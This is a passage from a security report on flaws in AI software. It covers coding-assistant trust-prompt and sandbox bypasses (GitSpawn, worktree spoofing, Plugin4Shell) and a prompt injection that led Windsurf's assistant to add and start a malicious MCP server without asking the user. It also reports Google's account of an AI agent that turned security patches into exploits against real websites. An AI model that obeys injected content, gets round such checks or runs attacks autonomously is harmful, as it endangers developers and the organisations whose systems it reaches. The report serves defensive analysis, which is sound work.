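Other flaws in AI products have nothing to do with the model. Ma and colleagues give two examples that an attacker could exploit without getting a model to write anything. LiteLLM, a gateway to model providers, had an SSRF flaw that outsiders could trigger through ordinary settings (CVE-2024-6587), and Open WebUI, another chat interface, had a path traversal flaw (CVE-2024-7034).

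### How common these flaws are

To measure how often attacks require a model, Ma and colleagues started with 230 open-source components from huntr, a program that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software. They searched three public databases for flaws in these components and found 2,888 after removing duplicates. Five security researchers then traced how an attacker would exploit each flaw and determined whether the attack required a model.

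They judged that 2,772 of the flaws had nothing to do with language models. Of the other 116, an attacker could exploit 75 without a model's involvement, and 41 required it:

| What the software did with the model's output | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Ran it as code or evaluated it as an expression | 20 |
| Sent it to a database as a query | 7 |
| Used it to choose a tool or the tool's inputs | 7 |
| Displayed it without removing harmful content | 4 |
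| Parsed it or passed it to other functions unsafely | 3 |

The 41 make up 1.4% of the original collection but 35% of the 116. Prompt injection played a part in 18 of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues read closely. The estimates differ so much mainly because each starts from a different collection. A large AI library can have many file-handling and web flaws, which would lower the share, while a search for advisories about language models will find more cases involving them.

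Flaws that need a model tend to be severe. Ma and colleagues found that 51.2% of the 41 such flaws were Critical, a larger share than in any comparison group. The size of the gap is uncertain because their paper gives two different sets of figures for it. The flaws scored highly partly because 65.9% of them were injection or code-execution weaknesses, which usually score highly in conventional software too.

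Academic research has focused more on prompts than on the software that acts on them. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) screened 743 records and reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt mainly with attacks on a model's inputs, including prompt injection. Four papers (4.7%) dealt with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defenses by 3.9 to 1.

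### Whether repairing them is harder

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could repair the 116 flaws. They tried all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models. They counted a repair as successful only if the program still built, blocked every test attack and passed every test of its normal functions.

On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model, 10.8 percentage points below their success rate on the other flaws in AI software. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5, which are weaker than the best available in December 2026, so the absolute rates are out of date. The difference between the two groups is more informative, although 41 flaws is a small sample.

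Flaws that needed a model had about 0.58 times the odds of a successful repair (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). The difference remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted separately for repair tool, programming language, severity and year. When they adjusted for everything at once, the largest odds ratio was 0.78, which is a smaller difference.

Developers' fixes for flaws involving a model changed a median of 43 lines of code, compared with 14 for other flaws. Developers often have to keep a useful but risky function working, such as letting a model query a database, while preventing its misuse.

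Many of the failed repairs blocked some attacks but not others. In the LlamaIndex case, an agent wrote a filter that searched the model's SQL for dangerous words, but it also rejected harmless queries that contained one of those words. In ChuanhuChatGPT, an agent cleaned messages in the usual part of the program but missed another path that messages could take to the page.

Human developers left similar gaps when fixing flaws in MLflow, SGLang and Langflow, and most of those flaws did not involve a model's output. A model makes a complete fix harder because it can generate the same request in many forms.

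### Ordinary flaws or a new kind

There is a strong case for treating the flaws in software like Langflow as ordinary ones. Requiring a login, refusing requests from unknown websites and checking where a file name leads would have prevented much of the damage, and web developers have known to do these things for decades. A company that concentrated on prompt injection but left automatic login on would have been guarding against the less likely attack. Check Point, the security company that published Porat's LangGraph findings, recommends similarly conventional measures: logins, divided networks, short-lived keys and no more access than an agent needs.

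The argument that a model creates a new kind of flaw rests on where the harmful text comes from. Developers have long known not to trust user input, but they can easily mistake a model's output for text their own program produced. A stranger who writes a web page, email or spreadsheet that the model reads may be able to influence that output, so checking the user's identity does not make it trustworthy.

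This difference changes how developers should look for flaws more than how they should fix them. A security review that traces only users' direct inputs will miss flaws that attackers can reach through the model's output. When developers treat that output as untrusted input, familiar defenses often work, as database permissions did in LlamaIndex and sanitizing displayed messages did in ChuanhuChatGPT.

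Conventional defenses are weakest when an agent's job is to run code or take actions that an attacker might also want. An agent that analyzes spreadsheets may need to write and run Python, and an agent that handles email may need to send messages. No filter can reliably separate a harmful request from a legitimate one if both use the same function in the same way. Developers can still limit which files, keys and networks the function can reach, or require a person to approve its most dangerous actions.

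## Coding assistants and tool connectors

A coding assistant is an agent that works in a developer's projects, usually on the developer's own computer. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. An attacker who targets Langflow usually has to connect to a server, but one who targets a coding assistant may only need to get a developer to open a folder.

### What an assistant does with a project

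When a developer starts a coding assistant in a project folder, the assistant typically runs Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, to see which files have changed. It also loads settings stored in the project. These can include hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, such as the start of a session. The developer then describes a task, the model proposes edits and commands, and the assistant carries them out with the developer's permissions. These permissions often cover access keys and the code of other projects.

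Most assistants limit what the model can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's manual mode starts with read-only permissions and requires approval before editing files or running most commands. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. These controls apply to the model's actions, so they may not stop a harmful command that the assistant's own software runs at startup.

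Teams store settings in a project so that everyone working on it gets the same tools and checks. This lets whoever wrote the project decide part of what the assistant does on other people's machines. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) lists ordinary reasons to open a stranger's project, such as a take-home test for a job, an open-source program that needs debugging or a vendor's sample application.

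Attackers already exploit this. In a campaign that Microsoft calls Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. The code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) then ran tasks from those projects. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, that installed hooks in Claude Code. The hooks ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project.

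### How MCP connects an assistant to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, lets an assistant use many outside tools without special code for each. The assistant contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers. Each server provides the model with tools, such as searching a database or creating a calendar entry.

A remote server already runs on another machine, and the assistant contacts it over the web. A local server is a program that the assistant starts on the developer's computer. The assistant and the local server exchange messages through standard input and output (stdio), the basic channels for passing text between programs.

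The assistant starts a local server by running the program named in a configuration, with the options given there. Anyone who can write that configuration can choose a program to run on the developer's computer. The program runs when the assistant starts the server, even if the model never uses any of the server's tools.

Claude Code asks for separate approval of the servers listed in a project's MCP file. Anthropic warns that plugins can also add servers, so the file may not list every server a session loads. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not audit the security of any MCP server.

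### The dispute over local connections

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that local connections have a design flaw because Anthropic's official MCP libraries run whatever command they receive. If a developer builds an application on these libraries and lets users influence the configuration, those users may be able to run commands on the application's server.

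OX lists ten products with flaws of this kind, although two of them share a CVE number, probably by mistake. In seven, an attacker could supply a command through the product's web interface or configuration. For one of these, the model provider gateway LiteLLM, the attacker needed an account. The flaw in DocsGPT, a tool for searching documents, instead let someone who could intercept its traffic change the type of connection. OX marked only LiteLLM, DocsGPT and the application builder Bisheng as patched.

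Attackers could exploit a flaw in the code editor Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) through prompt injection. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, explains that a malicious website could lead Windsurf's assistant to add a harmful local server to its own configuration. Windsurf saved the change and started the server without asking the user. OX says that Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI were vulnerable too, but that only the attack on Windsurf required no action from the user.

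OX estimates that the problem affects up to 200,000 installations and software with 150 million downloads. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* cautions that nobody has verified the download figure and that automated systems inflate such counts. Better evidence is that OX ran commands on six live services and that several developers had made the same mistake.

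Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behavior "expected". According to OX, the company considers the design a secure default and expects developers to check any input they pass to it. LangChain and Microsoft also told OX that the behavior was intentional. Their main argument is that a universal standard must be flexible enough to work with tools its designers never anticipated.

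ARMO, another security company, took a position close to Anthropic's, arguing that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing an npm package, which can also run code. The comparison works well for a developer who deliberately installs a server, but less well for Windsurf, where a website chose the program, or for a web application that accepts commands from strangers.

OX had asked Anthropic for four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* sets out:

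- Start servers from a fixed description, not from any command text.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Make developers turn on a clearly marked dangerous mode before building a command from changing input.
- Require marketplaces to list only servers with a security description signed by a verified developer.

None of these would be a complete solution. Many local servers start through general-purpose tools that download and run packages, so a blocklist including those tools would break many legitimate ones. OX's own list includes a flaw in Upsonic, an agent framework, that let an attacker use such tools to get around a list of permitted commands.

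Anthropic's case that MCP itself contains no vulnerability is stronger than the case against it. A developer can use a local connection safely by setting the command in advance, so the CVE numbers went to individual products, as they do when products use Python's pickle module unsafely.

OX has the better case that Anthropic should change the libraries. PyTorch's developers made restricted loading the default even though pickle works as designed. Requiring developers to turn on a dangerous mode would at least alert them to the risk, and it would hardly affect applications with fixed commands.

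### Settings that take effect too early

When a developer first opens a folder, code editors and assistants often display a prompt asking whether to trust it. The prompt offers little protection if the program has already acted on the folder's settings.

In 2025, Claude Code could run commands from a malicious project before the developer had answered whether they trusted it. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two causes. Claude Code ran Git before the developer answered, and Git allows a project's local settings to name helper programs for it to run. Claude Code also loaded its own project settings too early, and some of those settings run commands. In either case, a malicious project could take over the developer's account on the machine.

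In version 2.0.34, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running one Git command before the trust question. Nizry, a researcher at the code security company Sonar, then found that it still ran several others before the question, at least one of which an attacker could use. Version 2.0.71 fixed this and the problem with Claude Code's own settings.

VS Code and the JetBrains editors had made the same mistake with Git years earlier. VS Code's developers fixed it in 2021 by not running Git until the user trusts the folder.

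On September 1, 2026, Manifold Security published eight similar flaws in seven coding assistants under the name GitSpawn. In each case, the assistant ran Git to learn about the project, and Git started a program specified in the project's files. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the program ran outside the assistant's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In goose, an open-source assistant, the program ran before the assistant contacted a model.

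| Assistant | CVE number | Status on September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| goose | CVE-2026-72718 | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | CVE-2026-19590, 19592 and 19593 | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | None found | Fixed |
| Claude Code, at startup | None found | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | None found | Still vulnerable in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent | CVE-2026-71963 | Still vulnerable in 0.21.0 |
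| Qwen Code | None found | Still vulnerable in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | None found | Still vulnerable in 1.0.13 |

The GitSpawn attack works only if the project arrives as ordinary files, for example in a ZIP archive or on a shared drive. Developers usually clone a project instead, using Git to download a copy, and a clone leaves out the original's local Git settings, including the malicious ones. Claude Code's early loading of its own settings had no such limit, because those settings are part of the project and a clone includes them.

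The flaws are easy to find. paddo (2026) notes in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that vendors closed five of Manifold's reports as duplicates because other researchers had already found the same problems. OpenAI's three CVEs for Codex, each for a different Git setting, are credited to three unrelated groups.

Anthropic's later fix was narrower than VS Code's. According to paddo, a software developer who writes a security blog, Claude Code still runs Git before the trust question but removes dangerous settings each time. Every new feature that runs Git must therefore remove them too. The cloud review command, added after Anthropic's 2025 fixes, removed only some of them. VS Code's approach is safer because it doesn't depend on a complete list of dangerous settings, but an assistant that uses it can't show the state of the project until the developer answers the trust question.

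### Folders that pass for something else

Some assistants have wrongly treated a malicious folder as one that the developer had already approved. Git can keep several working copies of a project, called worktrees, that share one history. Each worktree has a file pointing to the shared data. Claude Code used this file to decide whether it already trusted a folder, but did not check that the file was accurate. A malicious project could therefore pass as part of a trusted one without Claude Code asking the developer for approval, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-40068 Claude Code arbitrary code execution*. An attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder. CraftedSignal's *Claude Code Trust Dialog Bypass via Git Worktree Spoofing* (2026) reports that version 2.1.84 fixed the flaw.

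According to Rapid7, a second worktree flaw, CVE-2026-55607, could let an attacker make Claude Code overwrite files in the user's home folder, outside the area its sandbox allowed, and so run code. To do this reliably, the attacker needed the developer to open a malicious project that also contained a prompt injection. Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw.

Many assistants are built into code editors or added to them, and the editors' older features can create further security risks. A feature that was reasonably safe when only the developer could use it may be dangerous once an assistant can also use it while acting on text from a stranger. The researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing combinations of editors and assistants and found more than 30 flaws in over ten products, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI. All the products tested were vulnerable. The findings, which Marzouk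 named IDEsaster, led to 24 CVE numbers, according to BeyondMachines.

### Runs with nobody to ask

Companies also run coding assistants on build servers, which automatically test and package each change to a program. Nobody is there to answer a prompt asking whether to trust a project, so the software needs a default. If the default is to trust it, an outsider who proposes a change to a public project may be able to run code on the server, which often holds keys for publishing software or changing cloud systems.

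Adversa AI's *TrustFall* demonstrates this risk with a malicious project opened in Claude Code. The attack needed one click on a developer's machine, to accept the trust prompt, but no clicks on a build server, where it could send the server's stored secrets to an outsider.

Google treated a related problem in Gemini CLI as a vulnerability and rated its severity 10.0, the maximum. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that Google responded by changing how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present. Operators can reduce the risk further by keeping secrets out of jobs that run assistants on outsiders' changes.

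### Plugins and the September 2026 finding

A plugin can add commands, hooks and MCP servers to an assistant in one step. Red Hat (2026) points out that each part gets all of the user's permissions, and that the user agrees only to the installation, not to each script the plugin may call. Developers often find plugins through a marketplace, a catalog that lists where to download each one.

A plugin's owner can change it after a marketplace has reviewed it. To guard against this, a marketplace can "pin" the plugin by recording a 40-character code that identifies the exact version it reviewed. The assistant is then supposed to install only that version.

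AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on September 17, 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned version from Git but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore label other code so that Git returned it instead, and the assistant would still report that it had installed the approved version. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the remedy as a single check that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

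AIR, a security company that sells its own plugin marketplace, calls the attack "zero-click". That is true only for people who already use a plugin whose repository the attacker controls and who receive its updates automatically. An attacker might gain control by stealing the owner's account or taking over an abandoned repository. This is plausible, since AIR had earlier found 925 add-ons in use that someone had hijacked by taking over their repositories.

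GitHub reduces the risk by rejecting the kind of label that the main version of the attack needs. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot users were therefore mainly at risk from plugins hosted elsewhere. Gemini CLI had a different version of the flaw, which GitHub's rule does not stop.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code version 2.1.179, in June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no sign of a Copilot fix from Microsoft by September 27. Google told AIR that it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. But FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) reports that enterprise customers can keep using it, which could leave them with a known flaw and no patch.

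None of the vendors had published an advisory by September 18, and the flaw had no CVE number. Claude Code's release notes did not mention the fix, much as MLflow's did not mention one in 2023.

### What a trust prompt can protect

A trust prompt works best when the assistant does nothing with the project's settings until the developer answers, and the developer declines. Its protection largely ends once the developer accepts. In early versions of Claude Code, the prompt asked whether the user trusted the files in the folder but did not properly explain that Claude Code could then run them without asking again, according to Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*.

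Anthropic now treats acceptance as consent to the project's entire configuration, and it rejected Adversa AI's report on those grounds. Adversa AI found the same behavior in the command-line versions of Gemini, Cursor and Copilot. Anthropic's position is reasonable for a developer who is about to build and run the project anyway. But someone may open an unfamiliar project in an assistant to check whether the project is safe, without expecting this to run anything.

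Even after a user trusts a project, Codex requires a second review for most hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has skipped these hooks until the user reviews and approves their exact definitions, and it requires new approval if a definition changes. The review does not cover the contents of scripts that a hook calls. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex would start a local MCP server from a trusted project without this second review. In Claude Code, a trusted project's settings could make the assistant's routine startup checks run a program from the project. Neither test needed a hook or a reply from the model.

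Claude Code saves a developer's trust decision for each folder, so a harmful change that arrives later in a trusted project may take effect without a new prompt. The initial decision is also hard to make well, because an attacker could hide something harmful in any of the project's settings, scripts or tools, and a reviewer has to check them all.

Datadog advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. The assistant's own sandbox is not always enough, because the GitSpawn programs ran outside it. Running the whole assistant in a separate virtual machine would also contain the programs it starts.

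## How fast published flaws are attacked and how many systems are exposed

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately so that the software's maker can prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. The maker then releases the fix with an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. Some attackers use the advisory to work out how to exploit the flaw. Meanwhile, each organization has to find its vulnerable copies and update them. Once attacks begin, CISA may add the flaw to its KEV catalog.

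Flaws are often attacked or made public before a fix exists. With a zero-day, attackers exploit the flaw before the software's maker knows about it.

### Three flaws from publication to attack

| | Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | Langflow, CVE-2026-5027 | Ray, CVE-2025-62593 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 17, 2026 | March 27, 2026 | November 26, 2025 |
| Fix released | April 14 | April 14 | By publication |
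| Earliest reported attack | March 18 | May 20 | By March 11, 2026 |
| CISA listing | March 25 | None by mid-August | August 17, 2026 |
| Federal deadline | April 8 | None | August 20, 2026 |

The first flaw was in Langflow's public workflows. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records that the advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on March 17 and the first attack reached Sysdig's decoy servers at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later. Sysdig found no public exploit code at that point and concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which contained enough detail to build an exploit.

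CISA listed the flaw eight days after publication, and GCVE gives the federal deadline as April 8. Langflow 1.9.0, the fixed version, came out six days after that deadline. Until then, operators could only restrict access to the vulnerable function, turn off public workflows or stop using Langflow.

The second flaw, in Langflow's file uploads, gave users more time to update. Tenable tried to reach the maintainers three times in January and February, according to The Hacker News, and then published its findings without a fix. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) describes an attacker who used the flaw to break into a decoy on May 20. Users who updated when Langflow 1.9.0 came out were 36 days ahead of that attack.

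Ray's users had even longer. A CIRCL record (2025) shows that CISA noted a demonstration exploit two days after the flaw became public. However, the security company VulnCheck did not list the flaw as exploited until March 11, 105 days after publication, and CISA listed it 159 days after that. Some of the attacks probably failed. GajShield reports that a botnet's attempts contained a mistake that should have made Ray reject them.

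Nobody could have installed a fix for the March flaw before the first attack, so only earlier precautions would have helped, such as keeping the server off the internet and giving it few keys. For the other two flaws, users had weeks or months to install a fix. Their difficulty was more likely finding every copy of the software, or treating the update as urgent before anyone had reported an attack.

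Administrators who wait for CISA to list a flaw as exploited before patching it risk patching too late. VulnCheck keeps a broader list of exploited flaws, which included 12 in Langflow by mid-August 2026. CISA had listed six of those, one on the same day as VulnCheck and two others 118 and 157 days later. The two organizations may require different evidence, so the gap does not necessarily mean that CISA was slow.

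### How typical these intervals are

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited about 39% of them before publication or within a month after it. For another 30%, the first evidence came more than a year after publication. The two problems in the Langflow and Ray timelines, early exploitation and exploitation long after publication, are therefore both common.

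*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed, at roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 and 194 in the two previous years. The share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. The median can fall without attacks getting faster if the mix of flaws changes, for example if researchers report fewer first attacks on very old flaws.

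Sysdig cites a project called Zero Day Clock, which reports that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Rounding or timing can't explain a gap that large from VulnCheck's median of 80 days, so the two projects must be measuring different events or different sets of flaws. Neither median is a safe estimate of how long a particular Langflow or Ray user has before attackers exploit a published flaw.

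Organizations generally take weeks to install fixes, with a median of about 20 days according to Sysdig. In Verizon's 2026 breach report, which used data from more than 13,000 organizations, the median was 43 days for flaws in CISA's catalog, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. Organizations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws. Even the best-run programs had 60% to 70% of them open after a week, which suggests that many agencies will struggle to meet CISA's new three-day deadline.

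AI products still accounted for only 28 of the 495 exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data, or about 6%, while website content management systems accounted for a third. The affected AI products included Langflow, Ray, MLflow, LiteLLM and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer.

### What an internet scan counts

SecurityWeek reported that about 7,000 Langflow servers were accessible from the internet when attacks on the file upload flaw became known. Such counts come from companies that try to connect to many internet addresses and identify the software from its replies. The number of servers open to attack may be lower, because some may require a login, run a fixed version, have the vulnerable function turned off or be decoys, and the same server may be counted twice.

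To count vulnerable servers, a scanner also has to determine each server's version or safely test for the flaw. Reiter and colleagues at VulnCheck say their company can see "hundreds" of Langflow servers that are still vulnerable. This is far below 7,000, although the two figures may come from different dates and methods.

A server that passes such a test is safe only from the flaws the scanner checks for. For example, most of the 7,000 servers were probably already running code with the two critical flaws that IBM disclosed in October, but no scanner could have checked for those flaws before then.

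Scans miss Ray clusters behind company firewalls and copies of Ray on developers' laptops, although the browser-based flaw in the table could affect both. For notebook servers, the most useful thing to know is whether they require a token, because a scan may count servers that do together with servers that let strangers run code.

### What decoys add

A scan can find servers but cannot show whether anyone is attacking them, so security companies use decoys called honeypots. An attack on a honeypot is good evidence that attackers have a working exploit, and it can show what they want. Exploitation began no later than the first attack on a honeypot, but it may have begun earlier, because attacks on real servers can go unnoticed.

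The number of addresses attacking a decoy can overstate the number of attackers. Sysdig recorded exploitation of the March flaw from six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four of them sent identical commands within about 35 minutes and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same machine, so the six addresses may represent only two attackers. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) reports 360 attempts to exploit a later Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, from roughly 20 addresses in the first few days.

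VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three flaws in its Langflow decoys. Automated tools can attack the same decoy repeatedly, so the total is not a count of victims. The decoys were also easy targets. The one an attacker entered on May 20 ran an old version with automatic login turned on. Many real servers may have the same settings, but decoy data cannot be used to estimate how many.

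### What attackers do with an AI server

Many attackers look for credentials. In the March attacks on Langflow, one intruder began copying the server's environment variables less than five hours after the first attempt. These variables often hold passwords and keys. Sysdig notes that such keys could let an attacker reach connected databases or tamper with software that the victim supplies to others.

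The attacker who entered VulnCheck's decoy on May 20 worked more slowly. Over the next ten days, they installed remote-control software, scheduled an hourly task, and then ran a program that collected credentials in about 20 seconds. A defender who checked the server in that time could have found the intrusion before the theft.

Another attacker, who wanted computing power, got into a different decoy on April 22, 2026 through CVE-2025-3248, a flaw that CISA had listed almost a year earlier, and started mining cryptocurrency 37 days later. The attacker then turned off the system's audit log, used a second Langflow flaw to install more software, and scanned for new targets. The attacker controlled the server for weeks and could have taken its keys too, so the risk went beyond the lost electricity and processor time that often lead people to treat mining as a nuisance.

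Intruders can also use AI at the victim's expense. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud account with an exposed GitHub token, turned on AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run unauthorized workloads. A key stolen from a Langflow server could be used the same way if it had enough permissions. Intruders could also resell such access, though there is no evidence of a sale in this case or in the decoy attacks.

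### AI on the attackers' side

In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system used, which Google calls exploit_agent. It used several language models to compare the code of popular web software before and after each security fix, infer the flaw, write an exploit and run it. Two months earlier, Google had not seen a fully autonomous system like this used against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

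Fixed flaws suit this method because an attacker can compare the two versions and examine only the lines the developers changed, which point to the mistake. Finding an unknown flaw might require searching the whole program. Google's analysts think attackers may therefore find it more efficient to use AI on published flaws than to hunt for zero-days.

The known targets of exploit_agent were mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. Its method of comparing code could also work on Langflow, Ray or vLLM, whose code changes are public. The method makes an unannounced fix, like MLflow's in 2023, more dangerous because it does not depend on release notes.

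In 2026, after two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers became public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. A campaign that probably relied on AI-built exploits began four days after disclosure and went on to hit hundreds of organizations. Attackers do not always need AI, and Sysdig did not attribute the March exploit for Langflow to it.

Much of the exploit code that AI produces is useless. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of two fixes to the programming language PHP on October 21, but most did not work. VulnCheck (2026) had already attributed much of the growth in public exploits in 2025 to AI-generated code, some of it nonfunctional or misleading. The number of exploits available for a flaw is therefore a poor guide to its danger, and defenders lose time checking which ones work. Autonomous attacks leave many traces,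 which for now makes them easier to detect.

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. VulnCheck's figures, which end in June, show little increase in early exploitation. Both sets of figures could be right if attacks accelerated over the summer, but one month is not enough to establish a trend.

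### AI-found flaws and the work of fixing them

Defenders use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Google's Big Sleep agent looks for vulnerabilities, and its CodeMender agent fixes them. Microsoft's monthly security update for July 2026 covered 622 flaws, three times the previous record of 206, set in June. CyberScoop (2026) links the rise to discovery by AI models.

Garrity combined two collections of AI-discovered flaws and found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 (1.3%), compared with 1.4% of all flaws in the first half of 2026. Garrity concluded that the evidence did not support the more dramatic warnings about AI-assisted discovery. The comparison is good evidence that flaws found by AI are not unusually dangerous once published. However, it leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit flaws that people found, so it doesn't show how much AI helps attackers overall. Garrity also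 wrote before Google's November report.

Discovery seems to be outpacing repair. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had identified 23,019 possible flaws through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to a restricted model to secure their software. By Garrity's count, 126 of these had led to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. Some of the rest may be duplicates, false alarms or flaws that received no CVE number. Others must wait until someone confirms and fixes them, and more than 150 had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's policy.

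Much of that work falls on open-source maintainers. They have to separate real reports from mistaken ones and recognize repeats, like the five that coding-assistant vendors closed as duplicates before GitSpawn became public. Langflow did not answer Tenable's messages, and LMDeploy did not answer George Chen's, although neither case proves that the maintainers were overloaded. AI can write some of the fixes, but a maintainer still has to check that each one covers every route to the flaw, and users then have to install it.

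A rise in published flaws is weak evidence that software is getting worse. The number of new CVEs grew 45% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew 10%. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the growth in CVEs partly to AI and partly to organizations clearing backlogs, more advisories on GitHub, and the first sustained scrutiny of many open-source projects.

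Counts of exploited flaws have the same bias. Garrity found that a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 closely coincided with three security companies starting to assign many more CVE numbers to WordPress plugins. VulnCheck knew of one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and added 11 that year, after setting up its own Langflow decoys. Attackers have clearly become more interested in Langflow, but part of the increase in VulnCheck's count probably comes from the company looking for attacks it would previously have missed.

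## What a tooling flaw exposes inside an AI lab

The harm from a flaw in a notebook server or scheduler depends on what the machine holds and what else it can reach. In an AI lab, the machine can hold an unreleased model and credentials for many other research systems.

### What a lab has to protect

A lab's most valuable files are usually the weights of its unreleased models. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting weights from theft, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, they need only computing power and a description of its architecture (how its layers are arranged), which they may be able to infer from the weights. They can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

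A thief who wants the weights of a leading model may have to move terabytes of data. Algorithmic methods, the techniques that improve training, are much easier to take. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that these methods exist in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass on some of them.

Training data is often less secret, because labs scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. But data that a lab commissioned or collected from its own users may exist nowhere else. Intruders can use stolen computing power directly, for example to mine cryptocurrency, while stolen credentials are mainly useful for reaching the lab's other assets.

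| Asset | Tools that hold it or can reach it | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Inference servers, model registries, training clusters | SGLang could send weights to a stranger's machine |
| Training data | Notebook servers, dataset converters, experiment trackers | MLflow let outsiders download files from its server |
| Algorithmic methods | Coding assistants, notebooks, office software | Claude Code could run a malicious project's program with the developer's permissions |
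| Credentials | Model gateways, agent frameworks, build servers | Langflow revealed keys saved in public workflows |
| Computing power | Schedulers, inference servers | Ray accepted jobs from anyone who could connect |

### Shared credentials and flat networks

Suppose a lab has an old experiment tracker that stores nothing but test results. If its key opens only its own storage folder, and the network lets it connect only to that folder, an intruder who exploits a flaw in the tracker gets the test results and little else.

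If all the lab's research tools share one account, the intruder can read whatever that account can, which might include weights. A flat network, in which any machine can connect to most of the others, makes this worse because the intruder can also reach internal services that accept messages from any sender, such as the channels between vLLM's processes. In the marimo attack, the intruder needed only a single cloud key to get into a private network.

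Shared credentials also weaken defenses that look separate. If two barriers each stop 90% of intruders and fail independently, about 1% of intruders get past both, but that rises to 10% if one stolen key opens both.

It is safer to prioritize machines for patching by what their keys and network connections can reach than by the data they store. Ranking by stored data would leave the old tracker until last. However, a machine's reach takes more work to determine and changes whenever someone adds a permission.

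### RAND's attack categories

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior or security staff at leading AI companies. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four categories have little to do with flaws in AI tools: stealing or guessing credentials, eavesdropping and other unusual access to data or networks, physical break-ins, and recruiting or coercing staff. Ordinary software flaws and mistakes appear in the other five:

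- *Running unauthorized code* covers published flaws that a victim has not patched, flaws with no complete fix, and zero-days. Most of the serious flaws in vLLM, SGLang and Langflow belong here.
- *Undermining the access control system* includes coding errors in the software that checks logins and permissions.
- *Bypassing the main security system* includes misconfigurations and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, such as a model saved in a forgotten tracker.
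- *AI-specific attacks* include exploiting flaws in machine learning software and using a prompt to make a system run code.
- *Supply chain attacks* come through outside code, services and vendors.

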